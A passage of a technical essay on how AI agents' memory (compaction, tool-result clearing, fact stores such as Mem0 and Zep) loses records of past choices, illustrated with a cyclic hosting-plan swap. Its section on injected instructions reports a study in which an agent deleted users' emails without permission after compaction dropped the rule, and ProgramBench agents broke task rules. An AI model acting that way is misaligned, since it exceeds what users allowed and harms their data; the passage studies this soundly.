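Allowing ties solves this example but not the general problem. Suppose a record has two links, Alder over Birch and Cedar over Dogwood. A ranking with Alder and Cedar tied at the top and Birch and Dogwood tied below them implies that Alder beat Dogwood, which the agent never decided. Any other ranking that respects both links also adds at least one unsupported comparison between an option in one pair and an option in the other.

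Even producing a valid ranking takes a lot of memory if the record is incomplete. Chakrabarti and colleagues prove that a program reading the links once needs memory of order n² to do it, even when the record is guaranteed to contain no loop. The ordered list that Haeupler and colleagues use to speed up the search does not avoid this requirement, because their program also stores the links.

### Which histories an agent can safely confuse

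All these results are for a memory that must always lead to the right verdict on the next choice, whatever it is. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (May 2026) proposes a theory of agent memory with a more practical standard, under which a memory is good if the agent makes nearly as good decisions with it as it would with its full history. The theory adapts rate-distortion theory, which studies how much quality is lost when data must fit into a given number of bits.

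In its model, an agent faces a query q after a history h. It doesn't see the history, only the query and one of K memory states to which the software has assigned the history. For each action a, Δ(h, a) is the value the agent loses by taking a instead of the best action for that history. Two histories h and h′ can share a memory state with a loss of at most ε if and only if

minₐ max[Δ(h, a), Δ(h′, a)] ≤ ε

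An agent with the same memory and the same query takes the same action, so two histories can share a memory without harm only if some single action is near-optimal after both. It doesn't matter how similar the histories sound when described.

Suppose an agent receives the query "accept a swap from Cedar to Alder for $5?" on 16 March. In one history, it has already moved the site from Alder to Birch to Cedar, and returning to Alder would waste the fee. In another, it moved the site from Dogwood to Cedar, and switching to Alder would be an improvement worth $8.

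| History | Loss from accepting | Loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Alder, then Birch, then Cedar | $5 | $0 |
| Dogwood, then Cedar | $0 | $3 |

If both histories lead to the same memory, the agent must either accept in both cases and risk losing $5 or refuse in both and risk losing $3. The software can therefore merge the histories only if the firm will tolerate a loss of $3.

The query determines what the memory must keep. For "which plan is the site on?", the right reply after both histories is Cedar, so the software can merge the histories and store only that word. For "how much has the firm paid in fees?", it needs to store only the total. Neither the plan name nor the total would help the agent decide about the swap.

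For a single yes-or-no query, two memory states are enough, one for "accept" and one for "refuse". This doesn't contradict the streaming bounds, because in this theory the software chooses the memory state after it receives the query, and K limits what the agent sees at that moment, not what is on the disk. The software still needs the evidence to choose the right state. If it must shrink the record before knowing which swap the host will offer, it can merge two histories only if, for every possible swap, some action is near-optimal for both. Any two of the 512 records above require different verdicts on some future choice. If no wrong verdict is near-optimal, the software can't merge any of them, and the memory again needs one bit per pair.

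Software can therefore discard more when fewer offers are possible. Suppose the host withdraws Birch for good after 9 March. The software can then replace "Birch over Alder, $5" and "Cedar over Birch, $5" with "Cedar above Alder by way of a withdrawn plan, $10 in total". A later swap from Cedar to Alder will still close a loop, and the software can calculate the loop's cost. But if Birch might return, the shorter entry would hide a loop between Birch and one of the other plans.

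Merging entries two at a time is risky even with the right query. Suppose the agent must pick one of three plans, Alder, Birch or Cedar. Alder or Birch would be fine after one history, Birch or Cedar after a second, and Cedar or Alder after a third. Any two of these histories share a good plan, but no plan is good for all three. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* also proves that finding the best way to group histories into K states is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

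The paper distinguishes the worst loss from the average loss, which matters for rare events such as loops. Suppose one history in a hundred ends with an offer that would close a loop, and accepting it would waste $5. If the software merges this history with the others and the agent therefore accepts the offer, the worst loss is $5 but the average loss is only five cents. A developer who tunes a memory for average performance has little reason to use space to store evidence of loops.

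The paper's own system, DeMem, starts by letting histories share a memory slot and separates them when the rewards for past actions show that they require different actions. The paper tests DeMem on questions about long conversations, among other tasks, but not on cyclic trades. In the three-swap example, each trade may look like a small improvement when scored on its own. Accepting would then earn a good reward after either history, so DeMem would not separate them. To learn the distinction, it would need a reward that includes the loss from the whole loop.

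### What a summary can hold when the question comes later

Most long-running agents shrink their history before it is clear what they will need from it. When the context window fills up, the software replaces the working history with a shorter version, usually a summary written by the model. Developers call this compaction. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues model it mathematically in *Context Compaction Theory*, published in August 2026. In their model, one procedure writes a summary of limited length from the history, and a second must answer a later query from the summary alone. They prove that the shortest summary that keeps the error below a given level is exactly as long as the shortest message that does so in the matching one-way communication problem, where Alice holds the history and sends a single message to Bob, who holds the query.

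The INDEX bound therefore applies directly to summaries. A summary written before the next choice is known needs as many bits as Alice's message to determine whether that choice closes a loop. A page of 3,000 characters, at one byte each, holds 24,000 bits. Once the two-group record covers more than about 310 options, no encoding of that size can support a correct verdict in every case.

Tirmazi and colleagues also compare two ways of making the shorter version. Selection keeps some items unchanged and deletes the rest, while generation writes new text. They give a task in which generation needs n bits and selection needs n log₂ n, so with 1,024 possible items generation needs 1,024 bits and selection needs 10,240. The nine pairs above show how generation can use fewer bits, because a grid of nine zeros and ones holds the same information as a list that names both plans in every link. A summary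 could be shorter than the stored links without losing any of them, but the model would have to write something closer to a table than to ordinary prose. How large the advantage can be for other kinds of query is an open problem.

The theory covers only a single compaction, which is the most favorable case. A later compaction starts from the earlier summary, so it can't recover anything the first one dropped. The bounds also cover only how much information the summary must contain. A long enough summary may still fail because the model writes it badly or misreads it later. The theorem also assumes that whoever chooses the query has not read the summary, so it doesn't apply to a seller who can read an agent's notes before making an offer, though reading the notes is unlikely to make the seller less dangerous.

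To compare a real service with the theoretical minimum, Tirmazi and colleagues tested Anthropic's compaction endpoint with the model Claude Opus 4.8. They gave it 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, and told it that the summary would be used only to answer whether a given address was on the list. They asked 200 such questions, half of them about addresses on the list, and repeated the test with three different samples. The error rates were 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5%, no better than guessing. When the full list stayed in the context window, the error rate was 2%.

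The summaries were about 1,800 characters long, less than one bit per address, so some errors were unavoidable. By the researchers' formula, the lowest possible error rate at that length is about a quarter. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure for recording a set that sometimes wrongly identifies other items as members, would have had an error rate of about a third. The model instead described the kinds of address on the list and wrote that it could not store them individually.

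The question in this test has the same form as "has the agent held this plan before?", the only question the software needs to answer in a plain series of swaps. The test shows that a model may summarise the general character of a list even after an instruction to preserve its members. But it used web addresses, not trades, and its list of 15,000 items is far longer than a small firm's hosting history. It does not show how often a summary of three swaps would omit one.

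The streaming bounds are likewise for the hardest records that can be constructed, which have many options and many links that no other links imply. An ordinary record may contain many redundant links. If it already contains Cedar over Birch and Birch over Alder, adding Cedar over Alder doesn't help reveal a loop, because any loop that uses that link can go through Birch instead.

Ordinary records are also small. An agent that chooses between two options three times a day produces 1,095 links in a year. If there are 1,000 options in total, each can be identified with 10 bits, so the links take less than 3 kilobytes. Even storing one bit for every possible pair of options would take only 62 kilobytes. Fees, dates and reasons make the record longer, and a model needs more space to read it as text than a program needs to store it, but no ordinary agent has to delete links to save disk space.

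## Running summaries and the clearing of old tool results

A record of three swaps takes a few lines, but the conversation around it can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. While looking after the website, the agent fills its context window by reading server logs, support pages and price lists. The software must then shorten the conversation, including the part about the swaps. Compaction replaces the conversation with a summary. Tool-result clearing keeps the conversation but deletes the output of programs the agent called.

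Both methods act within one conversation. They affect the three-swap example if the software reopens the same conversation every week, or if it saves the summary and loads it at the start of the next session.

### How a running summary is made

Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a version that runs on the company's servers:

1. The server counts the tokens in each request. By default it starts compaction when the count passes 150,000, and a developer can set the trigger as low as 50,000.
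2. The model writes a summary of the conversation so far.
3. The server stores the summary in a special block, and the model continues from there.
4. On later requests, the server drops everything before that block.

Other software sets the trigger as a share of the context window. The UK AI Security Institute's testing software uses 90% by default.

In the version above, nothing from before the block survives word for word unless the developer pauses the process and puts recent messages back. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends a different version, in which the developer's software requests the summary and can keep the last few turns unchanged. This helps an agent that is halfway through a job, but it does little to preserve the record of a trade made two weeks earlier, which is no longer among those turns.

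*Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for Anthropic's developers, points out that when the conversation grows long again, the model condenses the old summary along with everything else.

Suppose the software compacts the conversation at the end of each session:

| Summary written on | Text about the hosting plan | Link it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | "Moved the site from Alder to Birch for more storage" | Birch over Alder |
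| 9 March | "Site is on Cedar, moved from Birch for quicker support" | Cedar over Birch |

Both summaries are accurate, but on 16 March the agent has only the second one, which doesn't mention Alder. The agent therefore can't detect that moving to Alder would complete a cycle.

The agent can recognise the loop that day only if the link of 2 March survives two compactions and the link of 9 March survives one. If every summary keeps each link with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that both survive is r³, which is 73% for r = 0.9 and 34% for r = 0.7. The real chance may be higher, because a model that keeps one link is probably more likely to keep the next.

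### Where a finished swap fits in the summary

For the stated purpose of letting the model continue the task, Anthropic's default prompt tells it to write down "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc." Anthropic's *Context editing* prints in full an older prompt with five headings: task overview, current state, important discoveries, next steps and context to preserve. The older prompt is for compaction that runs in the developer's own software, a version Anthropic has deprecated in favour of the server version. Its headings still show what a fairly detailed prompt covers, and the table compares them with the parts of a choice record.

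| Part of the choice record | Nearest item in the prompt | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Plan taken | Current state | Kept for as long as the site is on that plan |
| Plan given up | Decisions and their rationale | Kept if the reason mentions it |
| Refused offer | Approaches that didn't work | Probably omitted, since the agent never tried it |
| Fee | None | Depends on the model |
| Date | None | Depends on the model |
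| Who chose | User preferences | The agent's choice may appear as the user's preference |

The third column is a guess based on the prompts' wording, because no published test has tried them on trades. A model following these prompts could still list every fee. But Anthropic advises against this older version for tasks that need "precise recall of early conversation details" or an exact state across many variables, and a series of trades needs both.

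He ran a small test of what a summary keeps. A research agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 read eight review articles on aging, each about 41,000 tokens long, and then condensed the whole conversation into about 2,800 tokens. He searched the summary for six details and found three central facts, such as the lifespan of a laboratory worm, but none of the three figures from appendix tables. The search only checked whether strings such as "18" and "60" appeared anywhere in the summary, so the three hits are weaker evidence than the three misses. A $5 fee in a long conversation about running a website seems closer to an appendix figure than to a central fact.

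A developer can replace the default prompt. For this research agent, He suggests telling the model to preserve every lifespan figure and effect size and its source organism. A hosting agent's prompt could likewise ask for every refused offer and every change of plan, including the plan given up, the fee and the date. Because the new prompt replaces the default entirely, it must also cover the rest of the agent's work. Requesting a detail does not guarantee that the model will preserve it, as the web-address test by Tirmazi and colleagues showed.

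With Anthropic's method, a developer can read the summary and check whether it mentions Alder. OpenAI instead returns an encrypted item, which it describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". With OpenAI's method, the firm could check for Alder only indirectly, by asking the agent about its earlier trades.

### What remains after tool-result clearing

Tool-result clearing needs no summary. When the conversation passes a set length, the server replaces the oldest tool results with a short note that it has removed them. It leaves the user's messages, the agent's replies and, by default, the calls themselves. Anthropic offers these options:

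| Option | Default | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `trigger` | 100,000 tokens | Length at which clearing starts |
| `keep` | 3 tool uses | Number of recent calls whose results stay |
| `clear_at_least` | None | Smallest deletion worth making |
| `exclude_tools` | None | Tools whose results the server never clears |
| `clear_tool_inputs` | False | Whether to delete the details of the calls as well |

Suppose the agent has one tool that lists the host's offers and another that buys a plan. By 16 March it has also read many server logs, and the server has cleared all but the last three tool results. The agent can still read the calls in the middle column below.

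| Date | Call that remains | Result that is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | `list_offers()` | Features, prices and fees of the plans |
| 2 March | `buy_plan("Birch")` | "Moved from Alder to Birch, $5 charged" |
| 9 March | `list_offers()` | Features, prices and fees of the plans |
| 9 March | `buy_plan("Cedar")` | "Moved from Birch to Cedar, $5 charged" |

The agent can work out that Cedar replaced Birch, but neither Alder nor any fee appears in the calls. It could still find the loop if a user had written that the site started on Alder, or if its own reply on 2 March had compared Birch with Alder, because clearing keeps both messages. Otherwise, it can't know that it is going back to Alder.

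A tool's designer can preserve evidence of a choice by requiring the agent to state it in the call. A call such as `buy_plan(from="Alder", to="Birch", fee=5)` records most of the choice, and it survives clearing as long as `clear_tool_inputs` stays off. A developer can also add the purchase tool to `exclude_tools` so that its receipts are kept. This takes little space, because a receipt is one line while a price list may fill pages.

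He recommends clearing results that the agent can fetch again, such as the contents of a file. An old price list can't be fetched again. If the agent calls `list_offers()` on 16 March, it gets that day's offers, and the terms it turned down on 2 March are gone unless someone saved them. But an order history will normally still show the purchase of Birch.

Clearing shortens only the version of the conversation sent to the model, and the developer's software keeps the full text. If the agent has a tool for writing notes, Anthropic's system warns the model before clearing begins so that it can save what matters. Whether the notes then include a $5 swap depends on the model.

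A developer who uses both methods with their defaults should note that clearing starts at 100,000 tokens and compaction at 150,000, so the model may have to summarise purchases whose receipts have already been cleared.

### What summaries dropped in a comparison of five strategies

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test of compaction on long tasks. The test used OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with four models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The tasks came from three benchmarks. In PaperBench an agent reproduces the results of a research paper, in ProgramBench it rebuilds a program without access to its source code, and in PostTrainBench it trains a small language model.

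They compared these strategies:

- The model summarises its own work, which is OpenCode's default.
- The software also clears old tool results.
- The software also saves the full history to a file, and the summary says where the file is.
- The software removes the model's earlier reasoning before the summary.
- A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes the summary.

No strategy beat the default. The last two lowered some scores a great deal. With either one, GPT-5.4's score on PaperBench fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6's hardly changed. The team also varied the length at which compaction started, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, the two GPT models compacted their history 15 and 28 times per run on average, compared with two times or fewer at the highest. Changing this threshold made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4,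 but GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, did worse on PaperBench at low settings. Gemini rarely reached the limit, so its results are weak evidence about the effects of compaction.

Steady scores did not mean that the summaries were complete. Each ProgramBench task begins with three rules: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet and must write its own implementation. The summary prompt explicitly requested constraints that should persist. Even so, the summaries omitted more and more of the rules:

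| Compaction | Rules missing, out of 3 | Share missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 31% |
| 10th | 1.93 | 64% |
| 15th | 2.41 | 80% |
| 30th | 2.65 | 88% |

Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Part of the rise in the table may come from these differences, because the GPT models compacted more often and so wrote more of the late summaries. The rise is also slower than it would be if every compaction removed 31% of the remaining rules, which would leave about 97% missing after ten compactions.

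Salle and colleagues then examined 44 real coding sessions in which users gave instructions along the way. They used a language model to extract 269 instructions and check whether the next summary contained each one. The summaries dropped 19% of the instructions overall. They dropped only 6.2% of the specifications of what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions on how to work and 36.8% of those on what to leave alone. A second model, used as a judge, put the overall loss at 24.5% but found a similar pattern.

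The paper's explanation is that an agent can recover whatever is also on disk. After compaction it can open its files to see what it has built, but no file contains the instruction "ask me before each step". This explains the steady benchmark scores well. It explains the sixfold gap less directly, because the judge read only the summary, and a model has no obvious need to repeat what the files already show. The paper also suggests that a model writes down what it needs to continue, and it can continue without the rules. This fits the gap better. A description of finished work also tends to reveal what the user wanted built. Similarly, "site is on Cedar" gives the result of the swaps but not the steps that led to it.

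Saving the full history to a file seems the most promising strategy for trades, since the file would contain every swap and every refused offer. In the experiment, it did not raise scores. On PaperBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed near their usual level, and GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Salle and colleagues do not report whether the agents ever opened the file, so the agents may have ignored it, or read it and found nothing they needed. These tasks seldom depend on a detail from early in the conversation, so the result is weak evidence about trades, where such a detail can determine whether the next purchase is a mistake.

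### How often injected instructions survive

Wang, Zhang and colleagues found much heavier losses in *Lost in Context Compaction* (August 2026). Their test suite, ConPact, measures whether summaries keep "side constraints", instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" that continue to apply while the agent does something else. The team wrote 15 such instructions and inserted each into 50 conversations, giving 750 instances per condition. They did this for ordinary chat, tool use and web research. Most conversations were about 100,000 tokens long, with the instruction in the first message.

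On average, 17% of the instructions survived. This average appears to include two methods that write no summary, one that keeps only the last five turns and one that deletes less informative words, and both kept almost nothing. GPT-5.4-mini, which did write summaries, kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. In the tool-use conversations, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the conversations grew longer, while the summaries stayed about the same size. A hosting agent might therefore lose less if its software summarised each short session separately, though each extra round of compaction could also drop something.

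The gap between 17% here and 81% in the real coding sessions probably has several causes. Wang and colleagues tested mostly smaller open-weight models. They also built the chat conversations by joining about 128 unrelated ones, so a model could reasonably treat an instruction from the first one as out of date. But artificial conversations can't fully explain the gap, because they also tested 126 instructions that occurred naturally in software projects, and no method kept more than 28.6% of those.

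A separate extractor that collected the instructions and added them to the shortened conversation after compaction raised retention above 90% in all three settings. Telling the summariser to look for such instructions helped less, and left retention in the chat conversations below 40%. For trades, the equivalent would be a list of choice records that the software itself maintains and attaches to every summary.

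### Finished trades and the traces they leave

Both studies measured instructions rather than trades. If models omit rules that are still in force, they may be even more likely to omit a completed purchase. Anthropic illustrates compaction with a support agent that handles a series of customer tickets. The agent can usually discard each closed ticket because the next customer has a different problem. A model that treats hosting swaps the same way will keep the current plan and drop the earlier ones, even though each swap affects whether the next is worth paying for.

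Losing the record of a trade may also do more harm than losing an instruction, because an agent may still follow a rule that it no longer has in writing. Wang and colleagues had an agent based on gpt-oss-120b suggest emails for deletion and instructed it not to act until told. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, and deleted emails without permission in 30 of them afterwards. Only 25 of the 100 summaries contained the instruction, so the agent still deleted nothing in most of the sessions where it was missing. In the ProgramBench runs, agents broke a rule in 0.6% of cases where the summary had dropped it and 0.3% of cases where the summary had kept it, a difference that could easily be chance. Good habits from training may explain this restraint, but training cannot replace a lost record of a past trade, such as the fact that this site was on Alder in February.

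However, a trade often leaves records outside the conversation, in the host's order history, the firm's invoices and the bank's record of each $5 payment. Salle and colleagues' explanation would then imply that trades are easier to recover than instructions, since an agent can look up a purchase but not a remark a user made once. In the three-swap example, a complete order history would be enough to show the cycle.

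The agent must still think to look up the earlier records, and a summary that reads "site is on Cedar" gives no hint that the order history matters. In He's test, the eight articles remained available after compaction, but the agent ran two searches, opened none of the articles and wrote its final answer from the summary. This was a single run, and the summary may have been good enough for the task.

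An order history also covers only part of a choice record. It may list the agent's and the user's purchases under the same account name, and it rarely gives the reason for a purchase. It doesn't list refused offers, so if a summary omits the free move to Cedar that the agent turned down in February, the agent can't recover that refusal from the host.

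## Stores that extract facts and update them

Some memory products store many short statements, such as "user is vegetarian", rather than a running summary that the software keeps rewriting. They search these statements when a new session begins. A model extracts the statements from a conversation in a step called fact extraction. It records a hosting swap only if it treats the swap as a fact worth storing.

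The company Mem0 makes open-source software that adds memory to assistants and agents. It has published its methods and prompts, and in 2026 it reversed its policy on outdated facts, so comparing its two designs shows how each policy affects the record of a series of choices.

### How Mem0 originally chose what to keep

Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe the original design, which had two phases:

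1. **Extraction.** A model receives the latest pair of messages, usually one from the user and one from the assistant, together with a summary of the conversation and the ten messages before the pair. It lists the facts in the new pair.
2. **Update.** For each new fact, the software finds the ten stored facts closest in meaning. The model compares them with the new fact and picks an operation: ADD a new entry, UPDATE an existing one, DELETE an entry that the new fact contradicts, or do nothing.

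*ElasticMem* (2026) reprints the extraction prompt, which gives the model the role of "Personal Information Organizer" and lists the kinds of facts to store, including preferences, personal details, plans and health. The model may use messages from both the user and the assistant, but the last line of the prompt limits extraction to facts and preferences "about the user", which excludes a swap that the agent made on its own authority. MemoryPlugin's *Smart Extraction*, a guide from a company with its own memory product, quotes a stricter variant in which the model is told it will be penalized for using anything the assistant wrote.

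Mem0 later acknowledged in *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) that its old system often ignored statements such as an agent's confirmation that it had booked a flight. On LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about past chats, the old system scored 94.3 on questions about what the user had said in a session and 46.4 on questions about what the assistant had said. The old system might therefore never have stored an agent's own trades.

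### The three swaps in the original store

No published test has run a series of trades through this pipeline, so the following example is hypothetical. Suppose the user comments on each swap in chat, for example "good, Birch suits us better", which gives the model a user preference to extract.

| Date | Extracted fact | Operation | Entry afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Prefers Birch | ADD | Prefers Birch |
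| 9 March | Prefers Cedar | UPDATE | Prefers Cedar |
| 16 March | Prefers Alder | UPDATE | Prefers Alder |

The store ends up holding one preference and no record of a loop. If the host offers Birch for $5 on 23 March, the swap will look as reasonable as it did three weeks earlier.

On 16 March, before the third swap, the entry "Prefers Cedar" might lead the agent to refuse Alder and save $5. But the agent would refuse only because it sticks to the latest recorded preference. The same habit would have kept it on Birch a week earlier and would also make it turn down real improvements.

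The examples in Mem0's published update prompt allow other outcomes. In one, the store contains "I really like cheese pizza", the new fact is "Loves chicken pizza", and the model merges them into "Loves cheese and chicken pizza". A model that followed this pattern could write "Likes Birch, Cedar and Alder", which lists every plan but omits which one the agent chose over which. In another example, the store contains "Loves cheese pizza" and the new fact is "Dislikes cheese pizza". The model deletes the old entry without adding the new one. If the user complained about Birch on 9 March, a model that copied this example would erase the preference for Birch and store nothing about the complaint.

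The overwritten text may survive elsewhere. Mem0's *Memory History* documents a request that returns every change to an entry, with the old text, the new text, the date and the messages that led to it. An update keeps the entry's ID, so the history under that ID would run Birch, Cedar, Alder. A full list of past plans is enough to find a loop in an unbroken series of swaps, but this history lacks the starting plan. It therefore shows a return to Alder only if the saved messages from 2 March mention that the site was on Alder. Someone must also request the history by ID, because an ordinary search returns the current text. If the model had deleted the entry and later added a new one, the history would be split between two IDs.

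### Why resolving contradictions removes the evidence

Updating is useful when a user's preferences change. In an example from Chhikara and colleagues, a user mentions being vegetarian and avoiding dairy, so the assistant should not suggest chicken in a later session. If this user starts eating meat again, an assistant that finds both statements without dates can't tell which one to follow. The update phase treats the later statement as a replacement for the earlier one. This works well for diets and home addresses, but earlier choices are the evidence of a cycle, and removing them leaves nothing in the store that contradicts the remaining preference.

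The wording of a fact matters as much as the operation. "Prefers Birch" and "prefers Cedar" appear to conflict, but "chose Birch over Alder" and "chose Cedar over Birch" do not, because any two choices in the three-swap example fit a single ranking.

A model that checked the new fact against one stored fact at a time would find no conflict, and all three comparisons would stay in the store. The original Mem0 showed the model up to ten similar facts at once, so the model could have detected the loop. But none of Mem0's four operations let it report an inconsistency. If it detected the loop and followed the instruction to delete contradicted facts, it would remove one of the older links, and the store would no longer contain the loop.

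### The April 2026 redesign

Mem0 dropped the update phase in April 2026. Its stated reason is that overwriting sometimes erased key information and deleting sometimes removed facts that mattered later. Its example is a user who moves from New York to San Francisco. A store that records the move is more useful than one that records only the current city, because the user may still refer to "your old neighborhood" in New York.

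Mem0's *Open Source*, a migration guide for developers, describes the new sequence:

1. The software retrieves ten related facts from the store, so that the model can avoid repeating them.
2. The model extracts new facts in a single call.
3. The software discards exact duplicates and adds the rest.
4. It links entries that mention the same names, to help later searches.

The new version also stores what the agent says it has done, and gives it the same weight as what the user says. The score on LongMemEval's questions about the assistant's statements rose from 46.4 to 98.2. These questions are about ordinary chats, so a benchmark of trades might give a different result.

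According to MemoryPlugin's guide, the new prompt calls for fuller entries, roughly 15 to 80 words long, and forbids the model to drop a name, date or number to save space. One of its examples is a user who switched from almond milk to oat milk after developing a sensitivity to almonds. That entry contains the old state, the new state and the reason. The equivalent for the second swap would be:

"On 9 March 2026 the assistant moved the site from Birch to Cedar for $5 because Birch's support was slow."

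This is most of a choice record, and three such entries would be enough to find the loop and calculate its cost. With the redesign, later choices no longer erase earlier ones and the agent's own purchases can enter the store, which removes two of the main losses.

An independent code review from May 2026, titled *Mem0*, confirms that the automatic process only adds entries. Developers can still update or delete entries through explicit calls. A separate cleanup routine can merge duplicates, resolve contradictions and prune old entries, but only when a user starts it and approves the changes. A firm that uses this routine could remove the same evidence as the original update phase did.

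### What an add-only store can still lose

A store that never deletes anything still can't supply a fact that the model never extracted. The new prompt covers messages from the user and the assistant. Suppose the price list reaches the agent as a tool result, and the agent writes only "Done, the site is now on Cedar". That message doesn't mention the fee or the offers the agent refused, so the model can't extract them. The model's input includes the plan the agent gave up only if an earlier message or stored fact mentions it.

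The model may also break one event into several entries. In an example from Mem0's *Custom Instructions*, the sentence "Yesterday, I ordered a laptop, the order id is 12345" becomes three separate memories, "Ordered a laptop", "Order ID: 12345" and "Order placed yesterday". A swap stored this way could become "Left Alder", "Moved to Birch" and "Paid $5". After three swaps, a reader would have to use the entries' creation times to work out which plan replaced which. The three copies of "Paid $5" would be exact duplicates, so the software would keep only one, and the loop would seem to have cost $5 instead of $15.

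Discarding duplicates could even hide the return to Alder. Suppose the entries describe states, beginning with "Site is on Alder" in February, then similar lines for Birch and Cedar. On 16 March the model extracts "Site is on Alder" again, and the software discards it because the store already contains that text. The newest entry is then "Site is on Cedar", and the store has no record of the swap that closed the loop. Dating each entry prevents both errors, and the new prompt requires the model to replace phrases such as "last week" with actual dates. Nobody has reported either error. They follow from the documented rule, and only when the model writes short, undated entries.

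A developer can reduce these risks with custom instructions, such as a rule that requires one entry per swap with both plans, the fee, the date and any refused offers. Mem0 has added a setting for separate instructions that apply to the agent's own memories, which seems a natural place for that rule.

Keeping everything makes the store harder to search. In the open-source version, a search returns 20 results by default, down from 100, and Mem0 also lowers the ranking of entries that nobody has used recently. Mem0's own results suggest that finding all three swaps together is also hard. On BEAM, a benchmark with up to ten million tokens of conversation, its hosted service scored 53.6 for putting events in order and 35.7 for resolving contradictions at one million tokens. At ten million, the scores were 20.2 and 32.5. It scored about 90 for following preferences at both sizes, but finding a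 cycle has more in common with ordering events and resolving contradictions.

### Zep: facts with start and end dates

Zep, another memory product, keeps outdated facts and records when they stopped being true. *ElephantBroker* (2026), a paper about a competing system, describes Zep's three levels: the original messages, the entities and facts extracted from them, and summaries of groups of related entities. Each fact connects two entities and has four dates, which show when the fact became true and stopped being true in the world, and when the software created it and marked it as expired.

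If the extraction works as intended, the three-swap example would leave these facts:

| Fact | True from | True until |
|---|---|---|
| Site is on Alder | February | 2 March |
| Site is on Birch | 2 March | 9 March |
| Site is on Cedar | 9 March | 16 March |
| Site is on Alder | 16 March | still true |

Each fact names only one plan, but the store keeps both the old plan and the new one after each swap. One plan's end date matches the next plan's start date, so a program can work out that Birch replaced Alder and draw the arrow. The second row for Alder shows the return. The dates would be the same if the agent had been forced to leave Birch because the host withdrew it on 9 March, so they can't show that the replacement was a choice. A firm with several sites would also need a separate series for each.

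Fees and refusals are harder to record as facts. A copy of the extraction prompt hosted by Glama, a directory of AI software, limits each fact to a relation between two distinct entities. "Cedar replaced Birch" meets this rule. "The agent chose Cedar over Birch for $5" involves the agent, two plans and a price, so the model must either fit the extra details into the wording of a two-entity fact or omit them. "The agent declined Cedar" also meets the rule but omits the plan the agent kept. That plan can be inferred from the dates, which show that the site was on Alder at the time.

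Zep also keeps the original messages, so someone could look there for details that the facts omit. Zep's documentation advises developers not to rely on summaries alone and to give the model facts with both dates. *Beyond Dialogue Time*, another 2026 paper on agent memory, objects that Zep ignores time when it retrieves memories. The paper does not test trades, but its objection matters here because the dates record the order of the swaps. Zep's design still preserves more of a series of swaps than the original Mem0 did, because an outdated fact remains in the store with the period in which it was true.

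### A-MEM: notes that change when new ones arrive

*A-MEM* (2025) borrows from the Zettelkasten, a method of keeping many small, linked notes. Each memory is a note with keywords, tags and a description of its context. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a new note can trigger changes to older ones, so that their descriptions reflect what the agent has learned since.

How much of a trade's record survives depends on what the model rewrites. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) describes the released code, which calls a model twice for each new memory. The first call analyses the new note, and the second selects which notes to link and writes new context and tags for the related ones, but doesn't change their text. A note that reads "Moved the site from Alder to Birch for $5" should therefore still name both plans after later swaps.

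The note's contextual description may change, however. On 2 March it might be "upgrade for more storage", and by 16 March it might be "early step in finding the right plan". The second description makes three inconsistent choices sound like one sensible search, and a model that relies on it may not look closely at the note's text. The links between notes run in both directions and show only that two notes are related, so they can't replace the arrows in a graph of choices. The link between the notes on Birch and Cedar would be the same whichever plan the agent had chosen.

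Across six models, *A-MEM* reports better results than competing systems on long conversations. It does not report testing whether a note still supports the original comparison after several rewrites.

### When the source of a choice disappears

A store can keep a claim but lose the record of who made it. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this authority collapse when the stored version permits uses that the original source did not. They built 350 pairs of customer-service conversations, with the same claim in both conversations of a pair, for example that the user's home city is Asterhaven. The user states the claim in one conversation, while in the other it comes from the assistant or a tool and the user never confirms it.

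Seven models turned these conversations into memories, using seven prompts. The table gives averages over the models for the three prompts adapted from Mem0 and from Graphiti, the engine behind Zep.

| Prompt | User's claims kept | Unconfirmed claims kept | Share of those kept that lost their source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, original | 60% | 8% | 95% |
| Mem0, redesigned | 72% | 34% | 50% |
| Graphiti | 63% | 33% | 72% |

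The original Mem0 prompt produced few errors of this kind because it omitted nearly everything the user had not said. The redesigned prompt kept four times as many unconfirmed claims and attributed them more carefully, but the share of all unconfirmed claims stored without their source still rose from about 8% to 17%. For trades, this suggests that the redesign makes an agent's choice more likely to enter the store and more likely to be recorded as the user's own. The test used adapted prompts that returned only a text and a type for each memory. Mem0's real extractor also returns an attribution, so the product may do better.

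Two kinds of pairs resemble the hosting example. In one, the assistant suggests a lasting choice and the user neither accepts nor repeats it, but the memory may record it as the user's decision. In the other, a tool reports an available option and the memory may record an intention to take it. If the agent suggests Cedar on 9 March and the store records "user decided on Cedar", a later check could report a cycle of choices that neither the user nor the agent made.

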